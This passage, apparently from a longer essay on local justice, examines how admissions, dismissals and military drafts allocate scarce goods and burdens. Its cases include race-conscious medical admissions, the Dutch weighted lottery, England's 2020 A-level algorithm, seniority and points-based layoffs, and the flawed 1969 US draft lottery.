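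Puelz (2026), in *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, analysed more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school in 2021 and 2022. He found that the school preferred Black and Hispanic applicants to white and Asian applicants with similar academic records, a practice the ruling was meant to end. He measured academic merit by combining grades with scores on the national entrance test for medical schools. On the first view of merit, this preference is unjust. Someone who thinks a medical school should choose the doctors a state most needs would reply that applicants with similar academic records are not necessarily equally good choices. The data can't resolve this disagreement, but they provide a baseline for measuring whether admissions changed after 2023.

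The federal government has been pursuing universities that it believes still consider race in admissions. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of doing so unlawfully (ABC News, *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions*, 2026). By the end of that month, George Washington University was the latest addition to Higher Ed Dive's list of accused institutions (*The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions*, 2026). Two federal departments also say that Berkeley's law school preferred Black applicants to white and Asian ones in its 2024 and 2025 admissions cycles (Law360, *DOJ Says Berkeley Law Is Racially Biased In Admissions*). A court could reject these accusations.

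*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an algorithm that could show a university how much average first-year grades would fall as it admitted a more diverse class. The algorithm predicts every applicant's grades and ranks Black and white applicants in separate lists. The university could then compare the predicted average for different numbers of students taken from each list. According to the paper, the algorithm cannot decide which trade-off the university should make. Filling places from separate racial lists was unlawful even before 2023, because in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's separate admissions track with reserved places.

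*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work at one selective university on what happens when an algorithm that ranks applicants no longer has data on race. The top of the ranking became less diverse, its academic merit did not meaningfully improve, and the results became more arbitrary for most applicants. This suggests there was little trade-off between diversity and academic merit at that university, which weakens the claim that race-blind ranking produces a stronger class. It does not answer the Supreme Court's objection to treating individuals differently by race, which applies whatever the effect on grades.

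### The Dutch medical lottery

For decades the Netherlands admitted medical students by a lottery in which better grades improved the odds. The blogger dohwan's post *의학교육 수련생 선발을 위한 추첨 활용의 논리적 근거* reproduces a 2021 article about the system from the *Journal of Graduate Medical Education*. On average there was room for about a third of applicants. Pupils with an outstanding average in the national school-leaving exam were three times as likely to get a place as those with a bare pass, and anyone who lost could enter again in each of the next two years.

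Suppose there are 300 applicants for 100 places, with 100 applicants in each of three grade bands, and the bands have weights of 1, 2 and 3. If the odds stay the same every year, the chances are:

| Grade band | Chance in one draw | Chance within three draws |
|---|---|---|
| Bare pass | 17% | 42% |
| Middle | 33% | 70% |
| Outstanding | 50% | 88% |

Higher attainment improved a pupil's odds in the lottery but never guaranteed a place. In 1996 an outstanding pupil lost for the third time and appealed, causing public and political outrage. Such a loss was bound to happen eventually, because at the odds in the table, one outstanding pupil in eight would lose three times.

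The government then dismantled the system in stages. It gave automatic places to pupils with an average of at least 8 out of 10, and from 2000 it let medical schools select up to half of their students. In 2017 it abolished the lottery because, according to DUB's *Lottery system makes a comeback at Dutch universities*, it wanted admission to depend on talent and motivation rather than chance.

Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* describes how selection had its own problems. Each medical school invented its own tests. One school asks applicants for their distinguishing achievements and states that delivering pizzas does not count. Parents paid for preparation courses, and a psychologist who had advised on selection recalled two professors who drilled their granddaughter for a week. The Education Inspectorate complained that the procedures produced unequal opportunities and that schools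 often could not justify their criteria. One pupil with high grades failed a personality test, asked to see her results and was refused. She got in the next year without any coaching, which suggests that the tests also involve a good deal of luck, although nobody publishes the odds.

In 2020 a parliamentary majority voted to let universities draw lots again, and the law took effect in August 2023. Folia's *Lower House passes bill* (2023) explains that the bill allowed selection, an unweighted lottery or a combination of the two, which could include a weighted lottery. Groningen, the first medical school to return to drawing lots, gives everyone with the right diploma the same chance. The University of Groningen's *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) does not permit weighted lotteries, partly to minimise inequality of opportunity. Three of the eight medical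 programmes now rely on a lottery alone, Utrecht fills 80% of its places by lot, and the other four select. The old lottery raised applicants' chances in proportion to their attainment, whereas the new one gives everyone who meets the required threshold the same chance.

Research on students at Rotterdam partly supports the sceptics. Selecting on CVs, reading tests or numeracy tests made little difference to how students performed in their first year. A trial study test, in which applicants learn some material and sit an exam on it, did predict success, but it put applicants with a migration background or a foreign diploma at a disadvantage. Rotterdam's medical school therefore faces a trade-off between predicted success and equal opportunity. A school that relies on CVs may be giving up equal opportunity without improving first-year performance.

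First-year results are also a poor guide to who will be a good doctor. Marieke Schuurmans, the vice dean for education at Groningen's medical centre, argues for drawing lots mainly because there are more suitable applicants than places and nobody knows how to pick the best future doctors among them. But instead of a pure lottery, she would prefer to reserve places for people from the region, who are more likely to stay and work there, and for underrepresented groups. The sociologist Lianne Mulder, who found unequal opportunities at every stage from primary school to specialist training, points out that a lottery among people with the right diploma cannot help those whom schools steered away from that diploma years earlier. She would give credit for speaking several languages, because many patients struggle with Dutch. Both proposals would choose students partly for the benefit to future patients,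 which selecting by exam grades or giving applicants equal chances cannot do.

### Programs that learn from past admissions

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. In the 1970s a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the first round of screening, hoping to save work and make decisions more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial, reports that Franglen studied how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial screening.

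The panel had been marking down women and applicants from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year might have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is about one such refusal for every eight interviews the school held.

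Franglen judged the program by how closely it agreed with the panel, and by that test it was excellent. In Kuppler and colleagues' terms, the program did the prediction task well, but the decision task went wrong because interviews went to the applicants the panel would have chosen. The panel's choices were discriminatory, so a more accurate program would have reproduced that discrimination more closely.

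St George's nevertheless had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Those percentages prove little without data on who applied, so the commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form to let schools check for bias. The program had made the bias at St George's visible, while any bias among selectors at other schools remained hidden in their individual judgments. Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that most of his colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. The school accepted the findings and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

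Universities still train models on their own past decisions. Lee and colleagues tested two such models at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle, before the Supreme Court's ruling. Both models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from school records, essays, activities and personal details, including race. One was trained on decisions from the previous year and the other on decisions from the previous two years. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from the previous year, the models ranked the admitted one higher 87% and 88% of the time. Admissions officers saw each estimate as a score from 1 to 10.

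Although the models were equally good overall, they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see for each applicant, so they could measure how much an applicant gained from getting the more generous model. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21).

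Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. The result is encouraging but less decisive than it sounds. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points is a relative increase of about a tenth. The margin of error runs from a small decrease to a relative increase of about a quarter. In nearly half of these cases, the two scores were only one step apart, so officers had little difference to react to. Larger gaps did not produce a consistent effect in either direction.

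The experiment was not designed to detect the St George's problem. If past officers had unfairly favoured some kind of applicant, both models would have learned to do the same, and swapping one score for the other would not reveal it. The ruling makes this more pressing, because a model trained on decisions from before 2023 may have learned preferences that are now illegal, and may keep applying them through essays or activities after its designers remove race. This university's safeguard was that the score never decided anything by itself. Virginia Tech has announced a similar arrangement for essays, in which an AI system scores them alongside human readers and trained staff make the final decisions.

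### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, but pupils in England still needed A-level grades, since most university offers depended on them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the exam regulator tried to supply the grades. The regulator asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject.

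The estimates were generous. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. If Ofqual had accepted the estimates, 37.7% of grades would have been A or A*, compared with 25.2% the year before. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out to equally able pupils elsewhere. This was a good reason to adjust the grades, and Ofqual did so with a statistical model. Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils taking a subject, and the figures below are for grade B or better.

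1. Take the school's results from the previous three years. Of 89 pupils, 38 got at least a B, or 42.7%.
2. Use national data to find how A-level results depend on GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. In the example, 94.5% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE got at least a B, but only 26.3% of those in the fifth tenth did.
3. Apply that national pattern to the school's earlier pupils. It predicts 38.3%, so the school had been doing better than expected.
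4. Apply it to this year's pupils. It predicts 43.7%, so they are a stronger group than their predecessors.
5. Work out the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, both past and present, and take the lower figure, here 0.89.
6. Adjust the school's past result by the improvement: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
7. Hand out the grades in the teachers' rank order. Since 47.5% of 35 is nearly 17, the top 17 pupils get at least a B and the 18th gets a C.
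8. Give each pupil a notional mark based on grade and rank, then set national grade boundaries so that the overall results match a national prediction. Pupils close to a boundary can move up or down at this stage.

The 18th pupil gets a C in step 7 even if her teacher estimated an A. Her own GCSE results count only as a small part of the group's average. The pupil in 35th place fails, because the calculation leaves 3.1% of the group, or about one person, without a pass. Schools that had been improving had a particular grievance, which appears in emails obtained by Schools Week's John Dickens (2021). If 30%, 42% and 54% of pupils had reached grade B in three successive, equal-sized year groups, the model would start from the average, 42%.

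When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades (39.1%) were lower than the teacher's estimate. Most of those were one grade lower, but 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more. Only 2.2% of all grades were higher than the estimate.

Ofqual's model could not make reliable predictions for small classes, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' generous estimates for those classes. Classes were small at 72% of the schools and colleges that taught Latin, but at only 9% of those that taught maths. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes at independent schools probably explain part of that gap, although the pupils also change from year to year.

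Ofqual had checked for bias between groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced any. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that adjustments to teachers' estimates were similar in size for richer and poorer pupils, though richer pupils lost slightly more at the top grades and poorer pupils slightly more at the lower ones. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. However, a one-grade drop is often enough to lose a university place, and pupils' main complaint was that their grades depended on what other people at their school had done.

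Lung patients' predicted survival also comes from data about other people. But allocating lungs requires a forecast, which can only be made from data about similar patients, whereas a grade is supposed to record what a particular pupil has achieved. Ofqual could rightly reply that nobody had sat the exams, so there was no achievement to record and every available method was some kind of prediction, but teachers had at least seen the pupil's work.

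Pupils protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept them. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil instead received the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade. This ended the most obvious injustice to individuals but restored most of the advantage that pupils with generous teachers had over pupils with cautious ones.

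## Layoffs: length of service, performance and family duties

Employers that have to cut jobs often dismiss the people who joined most recently. This lets them avoid judging individual workers, whereas universities try to judge each applicant. Americans call the rule "last in, first out" or "last hired, first fired". It allocates the remaining jobs by length of service, or seniority.

### Why unions and employers chose length of service

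The American public-sector union AFSCME's first argument for layoffs by seniority is that the rule is objective. According to its *PCS Toolkit Layoff FAQ* (2026), seniority makes it easy to understand who is losing a job. Everyone can look up a hiring date, and neither supervisors nor workers can change it. Pies and Viebranz add that workers under such a rule need not fear that someone will use discretion against them.

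Length of service is also a proxy for several other principles. It rewards past contribution, and it partly tracks need, because people who lose a job late in their careers may struggle to find another. It also benefits employers, because experienced workers have less reason to avoid training juniors who can't displace them. NCTQ's *Teacher Layoffs* (2010), an advocacy report critical of the rule, accepts the points about loyalty and late careers but disputes the common belief that the longest-serving teachers are the best. It says that third-year teachers are, on average, about as effective as veterans.

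*"Last Hired, First Fired" and Public Employee Layoffs* reports that unions regarded seniority clauses as essential to any contract and that hardly anyone questioned the clauses' fairness until the mid-1960s. The clauses spread in American schools from the 1970s. Kraft (2015), in *Teacher Layoffs, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement*, says supporters of the clauses wanted to stop discrimination and nepotism. By 2010, 75 of the 100 school districts in one national database followed seniority in layoffs.

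Laying off the most recent hires first tends to increase the number of layoffs, because they usually earn the least. An employer that must save $1.2 million can dismiss 15 people who earn $80,000 or 30 who earn $40,000.

### The cost to recently hired groups

Suppose a factory hired only white workers until 1965 and still employs 70 of them. It has since hired 15 Black and 15 white workers. If it now dismisses its 20 newest workers without considering race, and 10 of them are Black, then 67% of its Black workers (10 of 15) lose their jobs, but only 12% of its white workers (10 of 85) do.

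Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination, and courts have read it to cover some neutral rules that harm one group more than others. But Congress exempted "bona fide" seniority systems, meaning those that employers do not use to disguise intentional discrimination. Three Supreme Court cases showed how far that exemption reaches.

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company had kept Black and Hispanic drivers out of its better-paid long-distance jobs. A city driver who later moved to long-distance work had to start again at the bottom of the seniority list for layoffs and job bidding. The Court agreed that the seniority system prolonged the effects of past discrimination, but held that this alone did not make it unlawful. Individuals who suffered discrimination after the Civil Rights Act took effect could still obtain the seniority they would otherwise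 have had.

*Firefighters v. Stotts* (1984) came from Memphis, where the fire department had agreed to hire and promote more Black firefighters. When the city ran short of money, a district judge barred it from making layoffs that would reduce the Black share of the workforce. Some white firefighters lost their jobs or ranks while Black colleagues with less service kept theirs. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge could not override the seniority system to protect people who had not been shown to be victims of discrimination themselves.

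*Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986) concerned an agreement between a Michigan school board and a teachers' union. Layoffs went by seniority, except that the share of minority teachers among those laid off could not exceed their share of the staff. White teachers who lost their jobs under the exception sued, and the Supreme Court struck it down under the Equal Protection Clause. Justice Lewis Powell's leading opinion reasoned that a hiring goal spreads its burden over many applicants, each of whom loses one opportunity among several, while a layoff puts the whole burden on a few people who had built their lives around a job.

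Together, the cases left public employers little room to correct the racial effect of seniority during layoffs. American law therefore already treats layoffs differently from hiring, where an employer would have to justify a test that produced the same disparity. A system that checked every employment decision for demographic parity would reject layoffs that Congress deliberately protected. Elster's *Local Justice in America* treats layoffs as one of four case studies, and its publisher frames the issue as whether seniority violates equal opportunity or is the employer's only neutral criterion, though in the invented factory both could be true.

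### Germany's rule of social selection

German law aims to protect the workers who would suffer most from dismissal. When an employer cuts jobs for business reasons, the Protection Against Dismissal Act requires it to weigh each worker's length of service, age, duties to support dependants, and any severe disability. The employer compares only people in the same establishment who could do one another's jobs. Performance enters as an exception, since the employer may exempt people whose knowledge, skills or performance it has a legitimate interest in keeping. It may also exempt people to protect a balanced staff structure.

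The Act sets no weights for age, service, dependants or disability, and many employers use points tables. One well-known scheme, of a kind the Federal Labour Court has accepted, gives one point for each year of age up to 55, one for each of the first ten years of service and two for each later year. It adds eight points for a spouse, four for each dependent child and at least five for a severe disability.

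| | Karin | Emre |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 54 years: 54 points | 39 years: 39 points |
| Service | 12 years: 14 points | 10 years: 10 points |
| Spouse | None: 0 points | One: 8 points |
| Dependent children | None: 0 points | Three: 12 points |
| Severe disability | No: 0 points | No: 0 points |
| Total | 68 | 69 |

Under the German points table, Karin loses her job by one point. Emre would lose his job instead if one of his children stopped being a dependant, or if Karin had a severe disability. He would also lose it under a last in, first out rule.

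The table resembles a need rule, but it measures need by rough proxies. Karin's age counts heavily because older people find it harder to get work, even if Karin herself could get another job right away. Employers also have to know about workers' families and disabilities to apply the table. If, as a general safeguard against discrimination, a designer barred an AI system from using age, family status or disability, the system could not comply with this law.

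German courts have also had to decide what happens when an employer makes a mistake in the points. They once let every dismissed worker in the comparison benefit from a single error, even those who would have lost their jobs under a correct ranking. In 2006 the Federal Labour Court abandoned that approach for points systems, so an error now helps only workers who would have kept their jobs under a correct ranking.

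### Adding points or multiplying them

The German table adds its points, so a fifth child earns the same four points as the first. Elster also objects to fixed rates of exchange between skill and seniority. In a note that Pies and Viebranz reproduce, he suggests that a low-skilled worker should need more extra years of service than a highly skilled worker to make up for the same shortfall in skill.

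Let x be skill and y years of service. When a and b are both one half, the weighted sum ax + by and the product x^a · y^(1−a) both appear to weigh skill and service equally, but they rank these two workers differently.

| | Skill (0 to 10) | Years of service | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Anna keeps her job if the employer adds years of service and skill points, and Ben keeps his if it multiplies them. Under addition, one extra year always makes up for one lost point of skill. Under multiplication, the number of extra years needed depends on the worker's current service and skill. If Ben's skill fell from 9 to 8, about 1.1 more years would restore his score. If Anna's fell from 2 to 1, she would need 18 more years. Addition therefore lets a long career make up for almost any lack of skill, while multiplication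 favours people who are reasonably strong in both.

Multiplying criteria is awkward when one of them can be zero. In Elster's example of weighing ability against number of children, multiplication would give a childless worker a score of zero, however able. An employer could fix this by counting the worker along with the children. With equal exponents, a childless worker would then need twice the ability of a colleague with one child to score the same, while a worker with nine children would need only 10% more ability than one with ten.

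The logarithm of the product is a ln x + (1 − a) ln y, which is also a weighted sum, so the two forms differ less than they seem to. They differ in how fast each additional unit loses value, and a designer can get a similar effect by curving the ratings before adding them, as the American lung score does. The German scheme does the opposite for service. It counts the eleventh year twice as much as the tenth, which widens the gap between long-serving workers and everyone else. An employer that announces "half ability, half service" hasn't specified how much each additional unit should count, and the programmer who writes the formula may end up deciding.

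### What teacher layoffs show about performance

Critics of seniority argue that it protects weak workers and harms the people they serve. The best evidence comes from schools, where researchers can link teachers to their pupils' test results. From these results, they estimate a teacher's value-added, which is how much better or worse pupils do than their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict.

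In 2011 Donald Boyd and three colleagues published a simulation of layoffs among fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in New York City. They assumed the city had to cut spending on teachers' salaries by 5%, and compared dismissing the newest teachers with dismissing those with the lowest value-added. The two rules selected mostly different teachers. Those dismissed for low value-added were less effective than those dismissed for short service by about a quarter of a standard deviation in pupils' test scores. The gap is large partly because the study used value-added both to select teachers for dismissal and to measure their effectiveness.

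Kraft studied actual layoffs in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large North Carolina school district that cut more than 1,000 teaching posts in 2009 and 2010. The state bans collective bargaining, so the district could weigh performance, qualifications, staffing needs and length of service as it saw fit. It dismissed 58% of teachers whose average rating from principals was below standard and 4% of the rest. It still concentrated layoffs on newcomers, partly because tenured teachers had a right to return to vacancies they qualified for.

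Kraft compared pupils who moved up into a grade that had lost a teacher with pupils in other grades of the same school. The two groups had similar earlier test results, which supports the assumption that principals had not chosen which grades would lose teachers based on the pupils about to enter them. He then looked at how the effect on maths scores varied with the kind of teacher who had left.

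| Difference in the teacher dismissed | Change in pupils' maths scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One more year of service | −0.002 (p = 0.242) |
| Principal's rating one standard deviation higher | −0.034 (p = 0.050) |
| Value-added one standard deviation higher | −0.083 (p = 0.017) |

Losing a teacher at the 75th percentile of the principals' ratings lowered pupils' scores by about 0.05 standard deviations more than losing one at the 25th. When teachers were ranked by value-added instead, the difference was 0.11. Seniority added almost nothing to the prediction of scores. The pattern held when Kraft compared the same pupils over time, but the estimates were less precise and neither performance measure was statistically significant at the 5% level.

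The district's discretionary layoffs depended on more than merit. In 2009 it targeted retired teachers who had come back to work and were drawing a pension as well as a salary. They made up more than a fifth of that year's layoffs, even though their ratings were well above average. Dismissing them makes sense as a way to save money, and perhaps as a judgment about who needed a job least, but it did little for pupils. The district's approach did save jobs overall, since a pure seniority rule would have required 136 more layoffs that year to save the same amount in salaries.

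Defenders of seniority reply that effectiveness scores are noisy. Suppose that 40% of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between teachers and the rest is luck. The best estimate for a teacher who scores two standard deviations below average is then only 0.8 below. Any rule that dismisses the lowest scorers will therefore dismiss many teachers who had an unlucky class. Several years of data reduce the problem, but recent hires have the fewest years. In Kraft's data, principals' ratings also correlated only weakly (0.27) with value-added in maths, and value-added covered only maths and English teachers in five grades. Basing layoffs on the scores could make them less reliable, by encouraging teachers to drill for tests or even cheat.

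This reply weakens the case for dismissing people on one score, but it does not support the claim that layoffs by seniority remove the weaker teachers. Kraft concludes that a policy should use principals' judgment together with test data. His results also leave open how much a district owes to someone who has taught there for 20 years. In 2014 a California judge struck down that state's last-in, first-out law in *Vergara v. California*, objecting that it applied no matter how gifted the junior teacher was. An appeal court restored the law in 2016. The union lawyer Andrew Strom argued for seniority-based layoffs in *In Defense of Last In, First Out*.

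### The federal government's new order of retention

American federal law requires agencies to give "due effect" to four factors in a layoff: type of tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. It does not specify how to combine them. For decades the regulations ranked employees by tenure group, then by veteran status within each group, then by length of service. Performance came last and was credited as extra years of service. An "outstanding" rating counted for 20 years, the next level for 16 and "fully successful" for 12, averaged over three ratings. A layoff notice sent to staff in April 2025 by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) also lists 20 years as the maximum credit.

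The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets these rules, reversed the priorities in a regulation that took effect on 2 September 2026. OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026) describes the aim as a more "merit-based" system that puts performance ahead of tenure and length of service. An employee's three latest performance ratings now earn 7 points for level 5, 5 for level 4, 3 for level 3 and nothing below that. Veterans get 3 extra points, or 5 with a service-connected disability of at least 30%. Tenure and then length of service only break ties.

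In a memo to agencies (Kupor 2026, *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*), OPM's director uses four employees to illustrate the system. The table adds how the old rules would have ranked them.

| | Ratings | Veteran status | Service since | Old rank | New points | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 5, 5, 4 | None | 2018 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Singh | 5, 4, 3 | Veteran | 2013 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
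| Morgan | 5, 4, 3 | Veteran | 2020 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Taylor | 4, 4, 3 | Disabled veteran | 2023 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

If two of the four have to leave, Taylor and Rivera go under the old rules, and Taylor and Morgan go under the new ones. Taylor ranks last both times because of a less secure type of tenure, which used to outrank everything else and now only breaks the tie. The old rules ranked veteran status strictly above performance, so no rating could lift Rivera above a veteran in the same tenure group. The new rules add the two together, so more of one can offset less of the other.

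Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group that opposed the change, argued in a public comment that objective procedures limit favouritism and pretext in layoffs. Managers give the ratings, so the new system gives them more influence over who stays. Kraft notes that managers are often reluctant to give poor ratings. If they now rate almost everyone highly to protect their staff, many employees will tie, and length of service will still decide many cases.

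The order of retention matters only if some jobs in a unit remain. According to the HHS notice, everyone in the recipient's "competitive area", the part of the organisation within which employees compete to keep their jobs, would be laid off. In such a case, the boundaries of the area determine who loses their job. Under the new rules, an agency that eliminates a whole area within 180 days need not rank anyone, but it needs OPM's approval if it draws or materially changes the boundaries in the 90 days before sending notices.

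### Software, bad records and AI

In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, began modifying AutoRIF, a decades-old program that helps agencies work out layoffs. It was unclear at that point what the changes involved, but Kunkler (2025) warned in *Seems a bit DOGE-y* that an algorithm might end up firing federal workers. Most agencies were still ranking staff by hand on spreadsheets, according to sources quoted by The Independent.

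OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) describes a web application that produces the ranked list by applying fixed rules taken from the regulations, without artificial intelligence. A personnel officer uploads records such as tenure group, veteran status, service date and ratings. The assessment lists inaccurate data as a risk, and OPM relies mainly on agencies to check their own records.

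Bad records have caused trouble at HHS, though public accounts do not tie it to this program. In April 2025, the department told about 10,000 employees that they would lose their jobs. Seven sued, all alleging that their notices listed lower ratings than they had received. In *Jackson v. Kennedy*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so they remain unproven. In October 2025, HHS sent layoff notices to about 1,760 people instead of the intended 982. NOTUS (2025) reported that an official blamed "data discrepancies and processing errors".

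The 2026 rule makes such errors more serious. Under the old system, recording a level 4 rating as a level 3 took away about 1.3 years of credited service, which a long career could offset. It now takes away two points, which no length of service can offset. Employees also have a weaker route to correct a mistake. NADO's *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority* explains that appeals now go to OPM instead of an independent board, and that employees can't take OPM's final decision to the federal appeals court that used to review these cases. OPM therefore writes the rule, supplies software to apply it, and judges complaints about the result.

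Most documented cases in which software helped to choose people for dismissal come from outside this system. In 2021 the payments company Xsolla dismissed about 150 people after an analysis of their activity in email, chats and documents marked them as disengaged. In Britain, three make-up artists in the Estée Lauder group lost their jobs in a redundancy round that included a video interview scored by software, and the company later settled their claim. Houston's school district used value-added scores from a private company in decisions to dismiss teachers. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead because they had no way to check the scores, which were calculated with a secret formula.

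These cases show that employers have used such systems, but they are little evidence of how common the practice is, since private employers rarely have to publish how they choose. The systems also differ from the federal tool in what a dismissed worker can contest. According to Kupor, a federal employee given a layoff notice may inspect the complete list, with the ratings and dates behind it, and can recompute the ranking by hand. A teacher in Houston could see a low score but could not check whether the company had calculated it correctly.

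## Conscription: drawing lots for a burden

Employers that lay off by length of service consider each worker's hiring date, but an army that drafts by lottery ignores even differences of that kind. The United States returned to a draft lottery late in the Vietnam War, after more than 20 years in which local officials considered each man's circumstances.

### Local boards and deferments

The American draft of the 1950s and 1960s was local justice in Elster's sense. The federal government set the number of men it needed, and about 4,000 local boards of unpaid civilians chose them. Boards generally took the oldest first, from age 25 down, so a man could spend seven years not knowing whether he would be drafted. Different boards could decide similar cases differently, and in 1967 only about 1% of board members were Black.

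Boards could also defer a man's service, sometimes for so long that he never served. Students got deferments on grounds of efficiency, because the country would need their skills, and fathers on grounds of need, because their families depended on them. Both reasons are respectable, but men could enrol, marry or have children in order to qualify. The economists David Card and Thomas Lemieux estimated in 2001 that draft avoidance raised college attendance by four to six percentage points in the late 1960s. The agency that ran the draft partly wanted this effect, which it called "channeling".

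Men responded faster to the marriage rule. From 1963, draft boards called single men before married men without children. On 26 August 1965, President Johnson ended that preference for anyone who married after midnight. Joan Didion wrote in her essay "Marrying Absurd" that 171 couples married in Las Vegas that night. After that, marrying improved a man's position only if he also had a child.

Every deferment increased the risk for the remaining men, because the army still needed the same number. If a board has to send 20 men out of 100, each has a 20% chance of going. If 40 of them get deferments, the chance for the other 60 rises to 33%. Young men whose families could not pay for college were more likely to be among those without deferments.

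In March 1967 a presidential commission recommended a lottery, and President Johnson told Congress that only random selection came close to complete fairness. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) recounts that Congress then forbade Johnson to introduce a lottery without its approval. Opponents feared that fewer men would enlist or train as officers, but did not object to the randomness itself. Presumably many men volunteered only to avoid being drafted on worse terms, and some would no longer do so once they learned from a lottery that they were safe. President Nixon got the ban lifted in 1969 and ordered a lottery that November.

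Johnson had promised equal treatment for "all men in like circumstances", which left open whether a student and a factory worker were in like circumstances. The first Vietnam lottery kept student deferments. The government stopped granting new deferments for fatherhood in 1970 and for undergraduate study in 1971. Until then, the lottery could be fair only among the men who had no deferment.

### The draws of 1940 and 1969

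The United States had also drawn lots in both world wars. In 1940 each of 6,500 local boards shuffled its registration cards and numbered them. Officials in Washington then drew the numbers 1 to 9,000 to set the order in which every board would call its men.

Workers packed the numbered capsules into boxes of about 100, roughly in sequence, then emptied the boxes into the glass bowl from the 1917 draw. The bowl was too small, so officials added a plastic collar. They stirred the capsules with a paddle made from a rafter of Independence Hall, but witnesses said it did not reach deep enough, and some capsules broke open. Six numbers never came up, so officials held a "little lottery" at the end to order them.

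Walter Bartky and Samuel Stouffer, academics at the University of Chicago, noticed that none of the first 2,400 numbers drawn was between 300 and 600. A fair lottery would have produced about 80 in that range. According to Fienberg, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is less than 1 in 15 × 10^40.

The lottery of 1 December 1969 used birthdays. Officials put 31 capsules with the January dates into a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty part and pushed them into the January ones, then did the same for each later month. The January capsules therefore went through 11 rounds of mixing and the December capsules only one. An officer shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Before the draw, officials poured the capsules into a deep bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing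 mostly took from the top.

The first date drawn got number 1 and the last got 366, and men with low numbers had to go first. These are the average numbers for each month:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201 | July | 182 |
| February | 203 | August | 173 |
| March | 226 | September | 157 |
| April | 204 | October | 182 |
| May | 208 | November | 149 |
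| June | 196 | December | 122 |

In a fair draw, each month's numbers would average about 183.5, with some random variation. Fienberg measured the pattern with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and should be close to 0 if dates and numbers are unrelated. The correlation was −0.226, and chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about once in 60,000 draws. In 1970 the draft reached number 195, covering 26 of the 31 December birthdays but only 14 of the 31 in January.

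The 1940 result was far less likely to arise by chance than the 1969 result, but it probably did less harm. The local boards had already shuffled their cards, and if they did it properly, each man's number was random before anyone filled the bowl. Nobody had shuffled the birthdays, so the bad mixing in 1969 directly affected who had to serve.

The 1969 draw has a partial defence. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) argues that a draw can seem fair if all outcomes are equally likely as far as anyone knows, even if the process isn't truly random. The lottery officer did not know which end of the box he had poured from. If he had used the other end, the later months might have ended up at the bottom, so nobody could have told a man born in December beforehand that his odds were bad. But this defence depends on everyone's ignorance, so it is hard to offer to the losers once statisticians have published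 the pattern. A student asked a court to stop the draft until the government held a properly random draw, but the judge refused (Stilwell, *How the Vietnam draft wasn't as random as you think*).

For the next lottery, in July 1970, statisticians at the National Bureau of Standards used tables of random numbers to set the order in which officials loaded the capsules. Officials then drew each date from one drum and its number from another. A man's birthday would have given no clue to his number even if the drums had never turned. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, considers the new method much better, though more complicated.

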